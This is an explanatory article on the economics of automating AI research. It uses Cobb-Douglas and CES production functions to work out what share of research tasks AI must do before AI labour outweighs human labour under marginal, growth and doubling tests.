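# How much of AI research must be automated before AI inputs outweigh human inputs in software progress

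## How human and AI work combine to produce software progress

Software progress in artificial intelligence means that better algorithms, training methods and tools let AI systems achieve more with the same computing power. One measure is the time it takes to train a model that matches GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. More and faster chips are a separate source of progress, and their effect multiplies that of better software.

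Until recently, people did almost all of the work behind this progress. AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). If AI takes over more and more of the research, at some point its contribution will outweigh that of the people it works alongside. The share of research that AI must be able to do before that happens can be 9%, 50% or 99%, depending on what "outweigh" means and on how easily one kind of research work makes up for a shortage of another. Explaining this range requires a production function, which is the economist's name for a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output.

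### The three inputs

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new way of filtering training text would improve its models. Somebody has to come up with the idea, judge it worth testing, and write the code. Then the team has to train a trial model on a large number of chips and compare it with the old one.

Thinking and coding are labour. Human labour ($L$) is the work of researchers and engineers, and AI labour ($C$) is research work that AI systems do, counted in human-researcher equivalents. Experiment compute is the computing power used for trial training runs and tests. Experiments need a lot of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024, 10% of OpenAI's research computing power went into final training runs and the other 90% into training that never directly shaped a public product.

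AI labour also runs on chips, which makes it easy to confuse with experiment compute, but these chips do a different job. They run finished models that act as researchers. The supply of AI labour is therefore a product:

$$C = e \times K$$

where $K$ is the computing power that runs the AI researchers and $e$ is their efficiency, the research work they deliver per unit of computing power.

Chan and colleagues roughly estimate how many human researchers AI could match on OpenAI's existing chips, if AI systems were as good as human experts at research and cost no more to run than present models. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). On a set of AI research tasks, models produced around 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which can stand in for one researcher's day. Dividing the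 first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, and allowing a factor of ten either way gives 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ thousands. Because the estimate assumes AI systems that match human experts, it is weak evidence of how much useful research AI does now.

The efficiency term creates the feedback. A software improvement that halves the computing power an AI researcher needs doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, and those researchers can then look for the next improvement. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Part of that fall came from better hardware, but a substantial part came from software. A company can also use a software improvement almost immediately, whereas new chips require years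 of manufacturing and construction.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy with wider feedback loops, where research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others and higher output pays for more research. Those loops matter for growth in general, but holding the stock of chips fixed makes it simpler to study the balance between people and AI within software research.

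### From research effort to progress

Human labour and AI labour together produce research effort ($R$). The standard equation for how research effort becomes progress comes from the economics of innovation, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes it as

$$\dot{A} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of AI software, $\dot{A}$ is its rate of improvement, and $\delta$ is a constant that sets the scale.

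The exponent $\lambda$ accounts for duplicated work. Two teams working in parallel will sometimes pursue the same idea, so doubling the research effort may not double the pace of progress. If $\lambda$ is 0.7, ten times the effort gives about five times the pace.

The exponent $\beta$ captures the way ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by $A$ makes this easier to see:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \delta\,\frac{R^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

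The left side is the growth rate of software. If $\beta$ is 1, each doubling of $A$ halves the growth rate that a given research effort can sustain. Tadepalli gives examples of gains that researchers can make only once, such as removing duplicated text from training data and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of training data. Further gains of that size are harder to find. Whether a growing supply of AI labour can overcome this difficulty depends on the returns to software research, and therefore on the ratio of $\lambda$ to $\beta$.

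Nobody knows these exponents well. Chan and colleagues average published estimates for three subfields of AI research and get 1.40 for $\lambda$ and 1.01 for $\beta$. A $\lambda$ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, the opposite of what duplicated work would cause. Tadepalli's model excludes this by assumption. It is also doubtful that $\lambda$ would stay constant if millions of AI researchers suddenly arrived. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that extra researchers help only to the extent that a project can be split into different useful tasks, done at the same time, and then recombined. The standard models assume that projects can be split this way without limit.

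Much of this uncertainty does not affect the comparison between people and AI. Both kinds of labour affect progress through $R$, so a 1% rise in $R$ speeds up progress by $\lambda$ percent whether people or AI supplied it. Comparing their contributions to research effort therefore does not require estimates of $\lambda$ or $\beta$.

That convenience depends on an assumption that Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, which is that all research inputs interact with the existing stock of knowledge in the same way. This may be wrong, because twenty million copies of one model might well duplicate each other's work more than twenty people from different laboratories would, and a single $\lambda$ cannot represent the difference. Cunningham and colleagues also include experiment compute in $R$, along with the two kinds of labour. Tadepalli leaves it out, which keeps the comparison simple but ignores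 any shortage of chips for experiments.

### Research as a collection of tasks

The crudest way to combine $L$ and $C$ into $R$ is to add them, so a thousand people and a million AI researchers make 1,001,000 researchers. Under this method, automation has no bottlenecks, and AI labour outweighs human labour as soon as there is more of it.

Tadepalli objects to adding up researchers as if they differed only in how many units of research they supply. This would imply, absurdly, that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Most people who have done research will doubt that any such number exists. There are things the students cannot do, and adding more students does not help with those.

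A task model deals with this by splitting research into pieces and asking, for each piece, who can do it. The idea is older than its use on AI. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, studied inventions that save labour but require more capital, and found that only countries with high productivity adopt them, which widens the gaps between rich and poor. Research played no part in it. Aghion, Jones and Jones, three economists writing about AI and growth, took up the model in a simple form in which output is a product of tasks:

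$$Y = A\,X_1^{\alpha_1} X_2^{\alpha_2} \cdots X_n^{\alpha_n}, \qquad \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \dots + \alpha_n = 1$$

Each $X$ is the amount of one task that gets done, and its exponent measures how important the task is. Machines can already do some of the tasks. People do the others, and each unit of their labour completes one unit of a task.

Tadepalli applies the same idea to AI research, with computing power in place of machines. Research is modelled as a continuum of tasks, of which AI can do a share $f$, the automated share, and humans must do the remaining $1-f$. On tasks that AI can do, a unit of AI labour and a unit of human labour are interchangeable; on the others, AI labour is worth nothing. The share weights tasks by their importance to the research, so it has no fixed relation to hours or lines of code. A company could have AI write nearly all its code and still have a modest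 $f$, if coding is a modest part of the research.

Suppose there are 100 equally important tasks, 1,000 human researchers, and AI labour equivalent to 100,000 researchers. If $f$ is 50%, each of the 50 human tasks gets 20 people, and each of the 50 AI tasks gets the equivalent of 2,000. If $f$ rises to 80%, each of the 20 remaining human tasks gets 50 people, and each of the 80 AI tasks gets the equivalent of 1,250. The remaining human tasks, which were short of labour, now have two and a half times as much, without any additional researchers or chips.

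AI can get better at research in two ways, which have different effects. Greater efficiency adds AI labour to tasks AI could already do, while greater capability raises $f$ and frees people to work on the remaining tasks. In Tadepalli's analysis, neither helps much for long without the other, because efficiency alone leaves the human tasks as a bottleneck and capability alone spreads a fixed amount of AI labour over more and more tasks. When AI labour is scarce, however, it makes sense to send people back to help with the tasks AI can do. For example, if AI labour were worth only 100 researchers and $f$ were 80%, each of those tasks would get barely more than one researcher's worth of AI work.

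### Elasticity, and how one task makes up for another

Comparing the pull of two inputs takes a measure that does not depend on their units. Economists use elasticity: the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1% rise in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. AI's elasticity, written $\eta$, is the percentage rise in research effort from 1% more AI labour:

$$\eta = \frac{\partial \log R}{\partial \log C}$$

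If 1% more AI labour raises research effort by 0.3%, then $\eta$ is 0.3.

In principle, one could estimate $\eta$ from a company's accounts. Cunningham and colleagues use the standard result that each input's elasticity equals its share of spending if the company chooses its inputs to minimize costs and doubling all of them would double research effort. However, they found no public data on what laboratories spend on running AI researchers. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months, so the share can change quickly, but its size is still unknown.

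An elasticity describes one input at one moment, so the effect of very plentiful AI labour also depends on the elasticity of substitution ($\sigma$), which measures how easily one task makes up for a shortage of another. For example, if coding becomes 1% cheaper relative to choosing which experiments to run, the amount of code a team uses for each choice rises by $\sigma$%. When $\sigma$ is below 1, the tasks are complements and the cheaper task takes a shrinking share of the budget. When $\sigma$ is above 1, they are substitutes and its share grows.

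In a hypothetical case, coding is a third of the work by importance and choosing experiments is two thirds. AI then makes coding a thousand times more plentiful, while the amount of choosing stays the same.

At $\sigma = 0$, every experiment needs one decision and one program, so extra programs alone add nothing. The team gains only by moving its former coders to choosing experiments. If they made up a third of the staff and are as good at choosing experiments as their colleagues, research effort rises by half and no further.

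At $\sigma = 1$, the Cobb-Douglas case behind the product formula above, a thousandfold increase in coding raises research effort tenfold, since ten is the cube root of a thousand. A millionfold increase would raise it a hundredfold. Research effort can keep growing without limit, but each further tenfold gain requires another thousandfold increase in coding.

At $\sigma = 2$, research effort rises about 126-fold, and the choice of experiments hardly matters. In practice, a team with unlimited code could use brute force, trying every experiment instead of choosing well. It would also need enough chips to run them all, so limited experiment compute might stop it even where the two kinds of labour are good substitutes.

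Tasks are complements whenever $\sigma$ is between 0 and 1, but how much they limit progress varies widely within that range. In this example, free coding can raise research effort by at most a factor of 1.5 if $\sigma$ is 0.5, but by up to a factor of 38 if $\sigma$ is 0.9. Only the first limit would feel like a bottleneck any time soon. Tadepalli assumes that research tasks are complements. The Radford example makes that plausible but doesn't show how complementary they are, and measured values of $\sigma$ are few and contested.

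Benjamin Jones (2025), one of the two Joneses who wrote with Aghion, says that what AI can do for any field of research depends mainly on the same three factors: the share of tasks AI performs ($f$ in the notation here), its productivity at those tasks (the AI labour $C$ that efficiency supplies), and the strength of the bottlenecks ($\sigma$). Cunningham and colleagues are warier of any such formula, because it depends on how human and AI researchers differ, which nobody understands well. In a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two of them, Whitfill and Cunningham, call the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the chain.

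Given $L$, $C$ and $\sigma$, one can calculate the automated share $f$ at which AI inputs outweigh human ones, once "outweigh" is defined. It could mean that 1% more AI labour helps more than 1% more human labour, that growth in AI labour accounts for more of the growth in research effort than growth in human labour does, or that research effort is at least twice what humans would supply alone.

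## Three tests of dominance, worked with a Cobb-Douglas function

All three definitions are easiest to try out on the Cobb-Douglas function, where σ equals 1. AI's elasticity then equals the automated share of tasks, so that share measures how much AI labour matters.

### From tasks to a formula

In the earlier example, 1,000 people work on 100 equally important research tasks. When σ is 1, research effort is the geometric mean of the amounts of labour on the tasks, multiplied by 100 so that 1,000 people working without AI supply an effort of 1,000.

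A product rewards even spreading. Three people on one task and one on another give 3 × 1 = 3, while two on each give 2 × 2 = 4. A company that wants the most research from its labour will therefore spread its AI labour evenly over the tasks AI can do and its people evenly over the others. If AI can do a share $f$ of the tasks, the labour per unit of task is $C/f$ on the automated tasks and $L/(1-f)$ on the human ones. The geometric mean weights these by $f$ and $1-f$:

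$$R = \left(\frac{C}{f}\right)^{f}\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{1-f}$$

With AI labour worth 100,000 researchers and $f$ at 50%, the Cobb-Douglas function gives a research effort of 20,000, the square root of 200,000 × 2,000. That is 20 times what the 1,000 people would supply alone. At an $f$ of 80%, it is about 66 times.

Taking logarithms separates the two kinds of labour:

$$\log R = f\log C + (1-f)\log L - f\log f - (1-f)\log(1-f)$$

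The last two terms contain neither $C$ nor $L$. They measure the gain from specialisation, with AI labour concentrated on some tasks and people on the rest, and they can at most double research effort (at $f$ = 50%). Differentiating with respect to $\log C$ leaves only

$$\eta = f$$

and the elasticity of human labour is $1-f$ by the same step.

### The marginal test

AI inputs pass the marginal test when $\eta$ exceeds one half, so the threshold is an automated share of 50%. If $f$ is 30%, 1% more AI labour raises research effort by 0.3%, and 1% more human labour raises it by 0.7%. As long as AI labour is more plentiful than human labour, the ratio between them does not affect these results, whether it is two or a million.

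This happens because, at σ = 1, the value of each unit of AI labour is inversely proportional to the total amount of AI labour. With a thousand times more AI labour, each unit is worth a thousandth as much, so the total value is unchanged. When tasks are harder to substitute, the value of each unit falls faster, and the threshold rises with the ratio.

The marginal test compares percentage increases, which can mislead. Suppose there are 1,000 human researchers and AI labour is 100 times human labour. Then 1% more AI labour is equivalent to adding 1,000 researchers, while 1% more human labour is ten people. At $f$ = 50% these two additions contribute equally to progress, so one more person contributes as much as 100 more AI researchers. AI can therefore pass the marginal test even when one more AI researcher contributes far less than one more person.

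### The growth test

Differentiating $\log R$ with respect to time, with $f$ held fixed, splits the growth of research effort into a part from AI labour and a part from human labour:

$$g_R = f\,g_C + (1-f)\,g_L$$

Here $g_C$ and $g_L$ are the growth rates of AI and human labour. The AI part is the larger one when

$$f > \frac{g_L}{g_L + g_C}$$

If both kinds of labour grow equally fast, the threshold is 50% again. The faster AI labour grows relative to human labour, the fewer tasks AI needs to be able to do.

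Economists usually give such growth rates in log points, the natural logarithm of the factor by which a quantity multiplies in a year. A doubling is 0.69 and a tripling is 1.10. For small changes, log points and percentages are nearly the same (2% growth is 0.0198 log points). Log points are useful because when two quantities are multiplied together, their growth rates add. AI labour is computing power times efficiency, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates.

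For human labour, Tadepalli uses 0.86 log points a year, or about 2.4 times. That figure sits between an estimate of 0.85 for OpenAI's staff and one of 0.88 for headcount across AI laboratories since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. For efficiency, Tadepalli uses 0.92, about 2.5 times a year. The most direct evidence for it comes from GPQA Diamond, a test made up of science questions at graduate level, on which AI systems have needed less and less computing power to match a given score. For chips, Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of 3.3 times a year, or 1.19 log points. AI labour then grows by 1.19 + 0.92 = 2.11 log points, just over eightfold a year, and the threshold is

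$$\frac{0.86}{0.86 + 2.11} \approx 29\%$$

All of these inputs are uncertain. Headcount includes people who do no research. The efficiency figure pools four estimates that range from 0.09 to 1.17. Using the lowest estimate instead gives a threshold of 40%, and using the highest gives 27%. Cunningham and colleagues assume that human labour triples each year, which would put the threshold at 34%. Tadepalli also concedes that the periods don't match, since the staff figures mostly start in late 2022 and the GPQA figures cover only April 2024 to November 2025.

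The growth rate of chips is the least reliable input. The formula uses growth in the computing power that runs AI researchers, which nobody outside the companies knows. Total chip growth is a substitute that would be accurate only if AI researchers got a constant share of all AI chips. Even the total is uncertain. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023. Sales add to the stock of chips, which can grow faster or slower than sales for a while, but the two growth rates converge in the long run. At a growth factor of 2.5 a year, the threshold is 32%.

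A change in the share of computing power that goes to AI labour matters far more. OpenAI announced that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding by AI rose a hundredfold in six months, which is 4.6 log points. Adding half a year of growth in chips and efficiency brings the total to 5.7, against 0.43 for human labour, and lowers the threshold to 7%. This example covers only one company and one kind of work, and the growth can't continue indefinitely because the share can't exceed 100%. But during a shift like this one, AI labour could account for most of the growth in research effort while doing a fairly small part of the tasks.

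Holding $f$ fixed leaves out the growth that comes from AI learning to do new tasks. With AI labour at 100 times human labour and $f$ near 20%, each further percentage point of automation raises research effort by about 6%. Under the growth test as defined here, this growth counts toward neither kind of labour. Counting it toward AI would lower the threshold from 29% to about 19% if $f$ is rising by five percentage points a year.

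### The doubling test

People working alone supply an effort of $L$, so AI inputs pass the doubling test when $R$ is at least $2L$:

$$\left(\frac{C}{L}\right)^{f}\frac{1}{f^{f}(1-f)^{1-f}} \geq 2$$

This has no simple solution for $f$, but it is easy to solve numerically. When AI labour is 100 times human labour, $f$ is 8.7%.

Automating nine of the 100 tasks roughly doubles research effort, and nearly all of the gain comes from the increase in labour on those nine. Before automation, each task has ten people. Afterwards, each of the nine automated tasks gets about 11,000 researchers' worth of AI labour, over 1,100 times what it had, and each of the other 91 gets eleven people. The added labour on the nine tasks multiplies research effort by 1.88, and the extra person on each of the others multiplies it by 1.09, which together make 2.05.

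Unlike the marginal test, this test depends on the assumed ratio of 100. The threshold is 13% if AI labour is ten times human labour, and between 6% and 7% if it is a thousand times human labour. The estimate of at least 2 million AI researchers on OpenAI's chips would imply a ratio in the hundreds or more, but only if the AI systems are as good as human experts.

Doubling research effort also may not double the pace of software progress. If $\lambda$, the exponent that accounts for duplicated work, is 0.7, the pace rises by about 62%.

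### Why the answers differ

A laboratory where $f$ is 9% and AI labour is 100 times human labour passes the doubling test but fails the marginal test, since 1% more AI labour adds 0.09% to research effort and 1% more human labour adds 0.91%. The results differ because the doubling test measures the total effect of having AI, while the marginal test measures the effect of adding slightly more. The first AI researchers on a task add far more than the last ones, so once each automated task has 1,100 times its old labour, the total gain is large but further labour adds little.

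The doubling test also treats the two inputs differently. Taking AI away from this laboratory would halve its research effort, but taking the people away would reduce it to zero, because 91 tasks would go undone. If each input were credited with what would be lost without it, AI would get credit for half the effort and people for all of it. The test is therefore a poor way to divide the credit, though it is a good way to find out whether AI has greatly changed the pace of research.

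The marginal test suits decisions about the future, such as whether a company would gain more from 10% more staff or 10% more AI labour, or which of the two a regulator would have to restrict to slow research. The growth test suits explanations of the recent past. If research effort rose in a year when a company both hired people and bought chips, the test can be used to estimate how much each contributed. Only this test's threshold depends on growth rates, so AI can pass it one year and fail it the next with no change in what AI can do.

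If "outweigh" means that AI has replaced people as the main input, the marginal test fits best, because it applies the same standard to both inputs and doesn't depend on a temporary burst of growth. The claim that AI already dominates at 9% automation means only that AI has made a big difference.

### When AI labour is scarcer than human labour

The formula for $R$ assumes that people do none of the tasks AI can do, which gives absurd results when AI labour is scarce. For example, with 1,000 people, AI labour equivalent to only 100 researchers, and an $f$ of 80%, the formula gives an effort of about 261, roughly three quarters less than the 1,000 people would provide without AI.

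No company would work that way. It would send people back to the automated tasks, and Tadepalli's Proposition 1 identifies when. People return once an automated task gets less labour than a human one, that is, when $C/f$ is smaller than $L/(1-f)$. Rearranging gives

$$f > \frac{C}{L+C}$$

Above this level people keep moving until every task has the same amount of labour. From then on it doesn't matter who does what, and research effort is simply the total:

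$$R = L + C$$

In the example, the limit is 100/1,100, or 9%, and $f$ is 80%, far above it. The company assigns 780 people to work alongside the AI on the 80 automated tasks and the other 220 people to the remaining 20 tasks. Each task gets eleven researchers' worth of labour, and research effort is 1,100.

Tadepalli proves the proposition for σ between 0 and 1, so Cobb-Douglas, where σ is exactly 1, is the limiting case. But the limit on $f$ doesn't depend on σ, and the argument about moving people to where labour is scarcest also works for Cobb-Douglas.

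When $R$ equals $L + C$, AI's elasticity is $C/(L+C)$, and further automation leaves it unchanged. Putting the two cases together,

$$\eta = \min\left(f,\ \frac{C}{L+C}\right)$$

For $\eta$ to exceed one half, both of its terms must exceed one half, so AI must be able to do more than half of the tasks and there must be more AI labour than human labour. If there is less AI labour than human labour, AI cannot pass the marginal test at any $f$, even 99%. In the example above, AI can do 80% of the tasks but has an elasticity of 9%.

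People who quote the 50% threshold usually leave this condition out, presumably because they picture AI labour as almost unlimited. The condition has not always held. Tadepalli's own calibration sets research effort over the past few years roughly equal to human labour, on the grounds that AI supplied only a small part of the total. AI labour is also hard to count in researcher equivalents. A company running millions of AI sessions a day might have less AI labour than it thinks if much of the output needs redoing.

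The doubling test requires nearly the same condition, since $R$ can never exceed $L + C$, so it cannot reach $2L$ unless $C$ is at least as large as $L$. The growth test is more lenient because AI labour grows faster than human labour. With the growth rates above, AI labour has to be only about 41% of human labour. The table gives the automated share that each test requires as AI labour becomes more plentiful.

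| AI labour as a multiple of human labour | Marginal test | Growth test | Doubling test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| 0.5 | impossible | 29% | impossible |
| 1 | a tie at best | 29% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 29% | 23% |
| 10 | 50% | 29% | 13% |
| 100 | 50% | 29% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 29% | 7% |

Tadepalli's limit is also useful when AI labour is abundant. When there is 100 times as much AI labour as human labour, the limit is 99%. One more AI researcher is as valuable as one more person only at that limit. Below it, people are the scarcer input on the tasks that matter most at the margin, even where AI passes all three tests.

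### What spending data could settle

Since $f$ is hard to observe, the equality between elasticities and cost shares is useful. Cunningham and colleagues derive it as follows. A company that wants a given research effort at the lowest cost buys each input until the last dollar spent on any of them adds the same amount of research. An input's price is then proportional to the research that one more unit adds:

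$$p_i = \mu\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial X_i}$$

where $X_i$ is the quantity of the input, $p_i$ its price, and $\mu$ a number common to all inputs. Multiplying both sides by $X_i$ turns the left side into spending on the input and makes the right side proportional to the input's elasticity. If doubling all inputs doubles research effort, the elasticities add up to 1, and each one equals the input's share of total spending.

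The Cobb-Douglas function meets that requirement because its exponents, $f$ and $1-f$, add up to 1. So when people do only the tasks AI cannot do, $f$ is the share of a company's research labour bill spent on running AI researchers. Experiment compute would need a separate entry. The marginal test is then whether the company spends more on running AI researchers than on paying human ones.

The growth test also becomes simpler. Cunningham and colleagues write the growth of research effort as an average of the growth of the inputs, weighted by spending. This is the equation for $g_R$ above with spending shares in place of $f$ and $1-f$, and it holds for any value of σ. With good spending data, one could run the marginal and growth tests for today's laboratories without knowing the automated share or assuming a Cobb-Douglas function. Those data would not be enough for the doubling test, because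 it compares the present with a laboratory that has no AI, which current spending figures don't describe.

Spending data could also test the Cobb-Douglas assumption itself. If σ is 1 and $f$ is constant, a company responds to a fall in the price of AI labour by buying proportionally more, so AI's share of spending doesn't change. A falling share would suggest that tasks are complements, and a rising one that they are easy substitutes. But a company whose AI can do more tasks each month will spend a growing share on AI labour even if σ is below 1, so the test needs a separate measure of automation. OpenAI's hundredfold rise should not have happened under Cobb-Douglas with a constant $f$, but a large increase in $f$ would explain it, and so would the company having previously used much less AI than it should have.

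That last possibility matters because the equality depends on companies choosing their inputs well. If a company chooses badly, its spending shares still show what it believes each input adds, according to Cunningham and colleagues. This makes spending shares less reliable for AI companies, which have commercial reasons to believe in their own products. An overenthusiastic company would spend too much on AI labour and appear closer to passing the marginal test than it is.

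### Unlimited effort from a few tasks

The most common objection to the Cobb-Douglas function is that it lets research effort grow without limit as AI labour increases, even if people still do most of the tasks. Suppose $f$ stays at 30%. AI labour worth 280 times human labour then gives ten times the research effort, and about 600,000 times gives a hundred times the effort. People still do 70% of the tasks, with less than one and a half times the labour per task that they had before any automation. It is hard to believe that a laboratory could do a hundred times as much research while choosing its experiments, or interpreting their results, hardly any faster.

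Tadepalli rules this out by assuming that σ is below 1. The tasks that only people can do then take up a growing share of the cost of research and eventually set its pace, which economists call a Baumol effect. With Tadepalli's baseline σ of 0.61 and an $f$ of 30%, even infinite AI labour would multiply research effort by only about 2.5. This objection weakens the 9% threshold most, because that threshold depends on nine tasks out of 100 absorbing over a thousand times their former labour and still turning all of it into progress.

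Modellers keep using the function anyway, partly for convenience. It needs only one number, $f$, to describe AI's influence, whereas any other σ also requires the ratio of AI to human labour, which nobody has measured well. A better reason is that, for small changes, every smooth production function with constant returns behaves like a Cobb-Douglas function whose exponents are the current elasticities. The function is therefore a reasonable guide to the effect of a little more AI labour, or to the sources of one year's growth if that growth is modest, but a much worse guide to the effect of multiplying AI labour by a thousand. Cunningham and colleagues, though wary of such formulas, use a Cobb-Douglas function for a narrower purpose, to combine an AI system's capability with the computing power that runs it.

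The absence of a ceiling also matters less than it first appears. At an $f$ of 5%, a tenfold rise in research effort would take about two billion billion times as much AI labour as human labour, and $f$ is unlikely to stay fixed while AI labour grows that much. Davidson and colleagues find, in their model of the wider economy, that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if tasks are automated fast enough. The stage in which AI supplies almost unlimited labour for only a few tasks would then be brief, and the ceiling on what that labour could achieve would keep rising as AI took over more of the other tasks.

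## How the threshold moves when tasks are hard to substitute

When σ is below 1, much of the surplus AI labour on automated tasks is wasted, so doubling research effort takes more than the 9% automation that was enough under Cobb-Douglas. The CES (constant elasticity of substitution) function allows any value of σ, so it can show how far each of the three thresholds moves.

### A more general average

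The Cobb-Douglas function takes the geometric mean of the labour on each task. The CES function uses a power mean instead. It raises the labour on each task to the power $(\sigma-1)/\sigma$, averages the results, and then reverses the power. As before, the company spreads its AI labour evenly over the tasks AI can do and its people evenly over the others:

$$R = \left[f\left(\frac{C}{f}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-f)\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

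Collecting the powers of $f$ and $1-f$ gives the form that Tadepalli uses:

$$R = \left[f^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}\,C^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-f)^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}\,L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The power mean becomes the geometric mean as σ approaches 1 and equals the harmonic mean at σ = 0.5. As σ approaches 0, it becomes the minimum, so the task with the least labour determines the total. If every task has the same labour, all these averages agree, and people working without AI supply an effort of $L$ whatever σ is.

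Suppose $f$ is 50% and AI labour is 100 times human labour. Each automated task then has 200 times the labour it would have in an all-human laboratory, and each human task has twice as much. The geometric mean of 200 and 2 gives the 20-fold gain already found under Cobb-Douglas. The harmonic mean is just under 4. The minimum is 2, in which case AI helps only by freeing half the staff to work on the remaining tasks, and nearly all of its output is surplus. With σ at 2, research effort would be about 60 times the human level.

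The range from 0 to 2 is no wider than the spread of published estimates. Tadepalli's baseline of 0.61 comes from *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu estimated the related trade-off between research computing power and research labour at 2.58 in one specification and −0.10 (in effect zero) in another.

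### Deriving AI's elasticity

To find what 1% more AI labour adds, call the two terms inside the brackets $T_C$ and $T_L$:

$$T_C = f^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}\,C^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}, \qquad T_L = (1-f)^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}\,L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

Taking logarithms of research effort gives

$$\log R = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}\,\log\,(T_C + T_L)$$

A 1% rise in $C$ raises $T_C$ by $(\sigma-1)/\sigma$ percent and leaves $T_L$ unchanged. That factor cancels the one in front of the logarithm, which leaves

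$$\eta = \frac{T_C}{T_C+T_L} = \frac{1}{1+T_L/T_C}$$

Substituting the two terms back in gives

$$\eta = \frac{1}{1+\left(\dfrac{1-f}{f}\right)^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}\left(\dfrac{C}{L}\right)^{\frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}}}$$

This formula comes from Davidson and colleagues, who write σ as θ. When σ is 1, the exponent on $C/L$ is zero and the expression reduces to $\eta = f$, the Cobb-Douglas result. When σ is below 1, the exponent is positive, so more AI labour per person increases the denominator and lowers AI's elasticity. When σ is above 1, more AI labour per person raises AI's elasticity.

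The elasticity η can be much lower when tasks are hard to substitute. In the laboratory with $f$ at 50% and AI labour at 100 times human labour, η is 50% under Cobb-Douglas, 5% if σ is 0.61, and 1% if σ is 0.5. With σ at 0.5, doubling the number of AI researchers would raise research effort by half a percent.

In a company that minimizes costs, an input's share of spending equals its elasticity, so that laboratory would spend only 1% of its research labour bill on AI, although AI does half the tasks. Benjamin Jones finds the same pattern for research machines in general in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). In his model, machines' share of spending never exceeds their share of the tasks, and the two are equal only when the machines are barely worth using. The better the machines are at their tasks, the smaller their share of spending. A small AI budget is therefore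 weak evidence that AI does little of the work.

### The threshold for the marginal test

At the threshold for the marginal test η is one half, so the second term in the denominator is exactly 1:

$$\left(\frac{1-f}{f}\right)^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}\left(\frac{C}{L}\right)^{\frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}} = 1$$

Raising both sides to the power σ and solving for $f$ gives the threshold, written $f^*$:

$$f^* = \frac{1}{1+\left(\dfrac{C}{L}\right)^{-(1-\sigma)}}$$

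This threshold follows algebraically from Davidson and colleagues' formula and is not estimated from data. At the threshold, the ratio of automated tasks to human tasks is $(C/L)^{1-\sigma}$. With 100 times as much AI labour as human labour and $\sigma$ at 0.5, that ratio is the square root of 100, or ten to one, so $f^*$ is 91%.

| AI labour as a multiple of human labour | σ near 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
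|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a tie at best) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 91% | 76% | 71% | 50% | 9% |
| 100 | 99% | 91% | 86% | 50% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 97% | 94% | 50% | 0.1% |

As under Cobb-Douglas, AI labour also has to exceed human labour. If AI labour is only a tenth of human labour and σ is 0.5, the formula's threshold of 24% is meaningless, because AI cannot pass the test at any $f$.

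With that condition met, the threshold cannot fall below 50% for any σ below 1. When AI labour is 100 times human labour, raising σ from 0.5 to 0.61 lowers the threshold by about five percentage points, while raising it from 0.61 to 1 lowers it by 36. The threshold therefore depends mostly on whether tasks are clearly complements or close to the Cobb-Douglas case.

### Why plentiful AI labour raises the threshold

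In the σ = 0.5 and σ = 0.61 columns, a company that buys ten times as many chips for its AI researchers moves further from passing the marginal test, even though its AI is no worse at anything and its research effort has gone up.

A laboratory with $f$ at 80% and σ at 0.5 shows how this happens:

| AI labour as a multiple of human labour | Research effort as a multiple of human labour | AI's elasticity |
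|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 5 | 80% |
| 10 | 9.6 | 62% |
| 16 | 12.5 | 50% |
| 100 | 21.6 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 24.6 | 1.6% |

Until AI labour reaches 4 times human labour, people still help with the automated tasks, and AI's elasticity is its share of all labour. Beyond that point, people do only the tasks AI cannot do, and labour on those tasks becomes relatively scarce. With σ at 0.5, a tenfold increase in labour on the automated tasks cuts the value of one more unit of that labour by a factor of 100, relative to one more unit on the human tasks, so the total value of labour on the automated tasks falls to a tenth of what it was, relative to the human tasks. AI therefore passes the marginal test only while its labour is between 1 and 16 times human labour.

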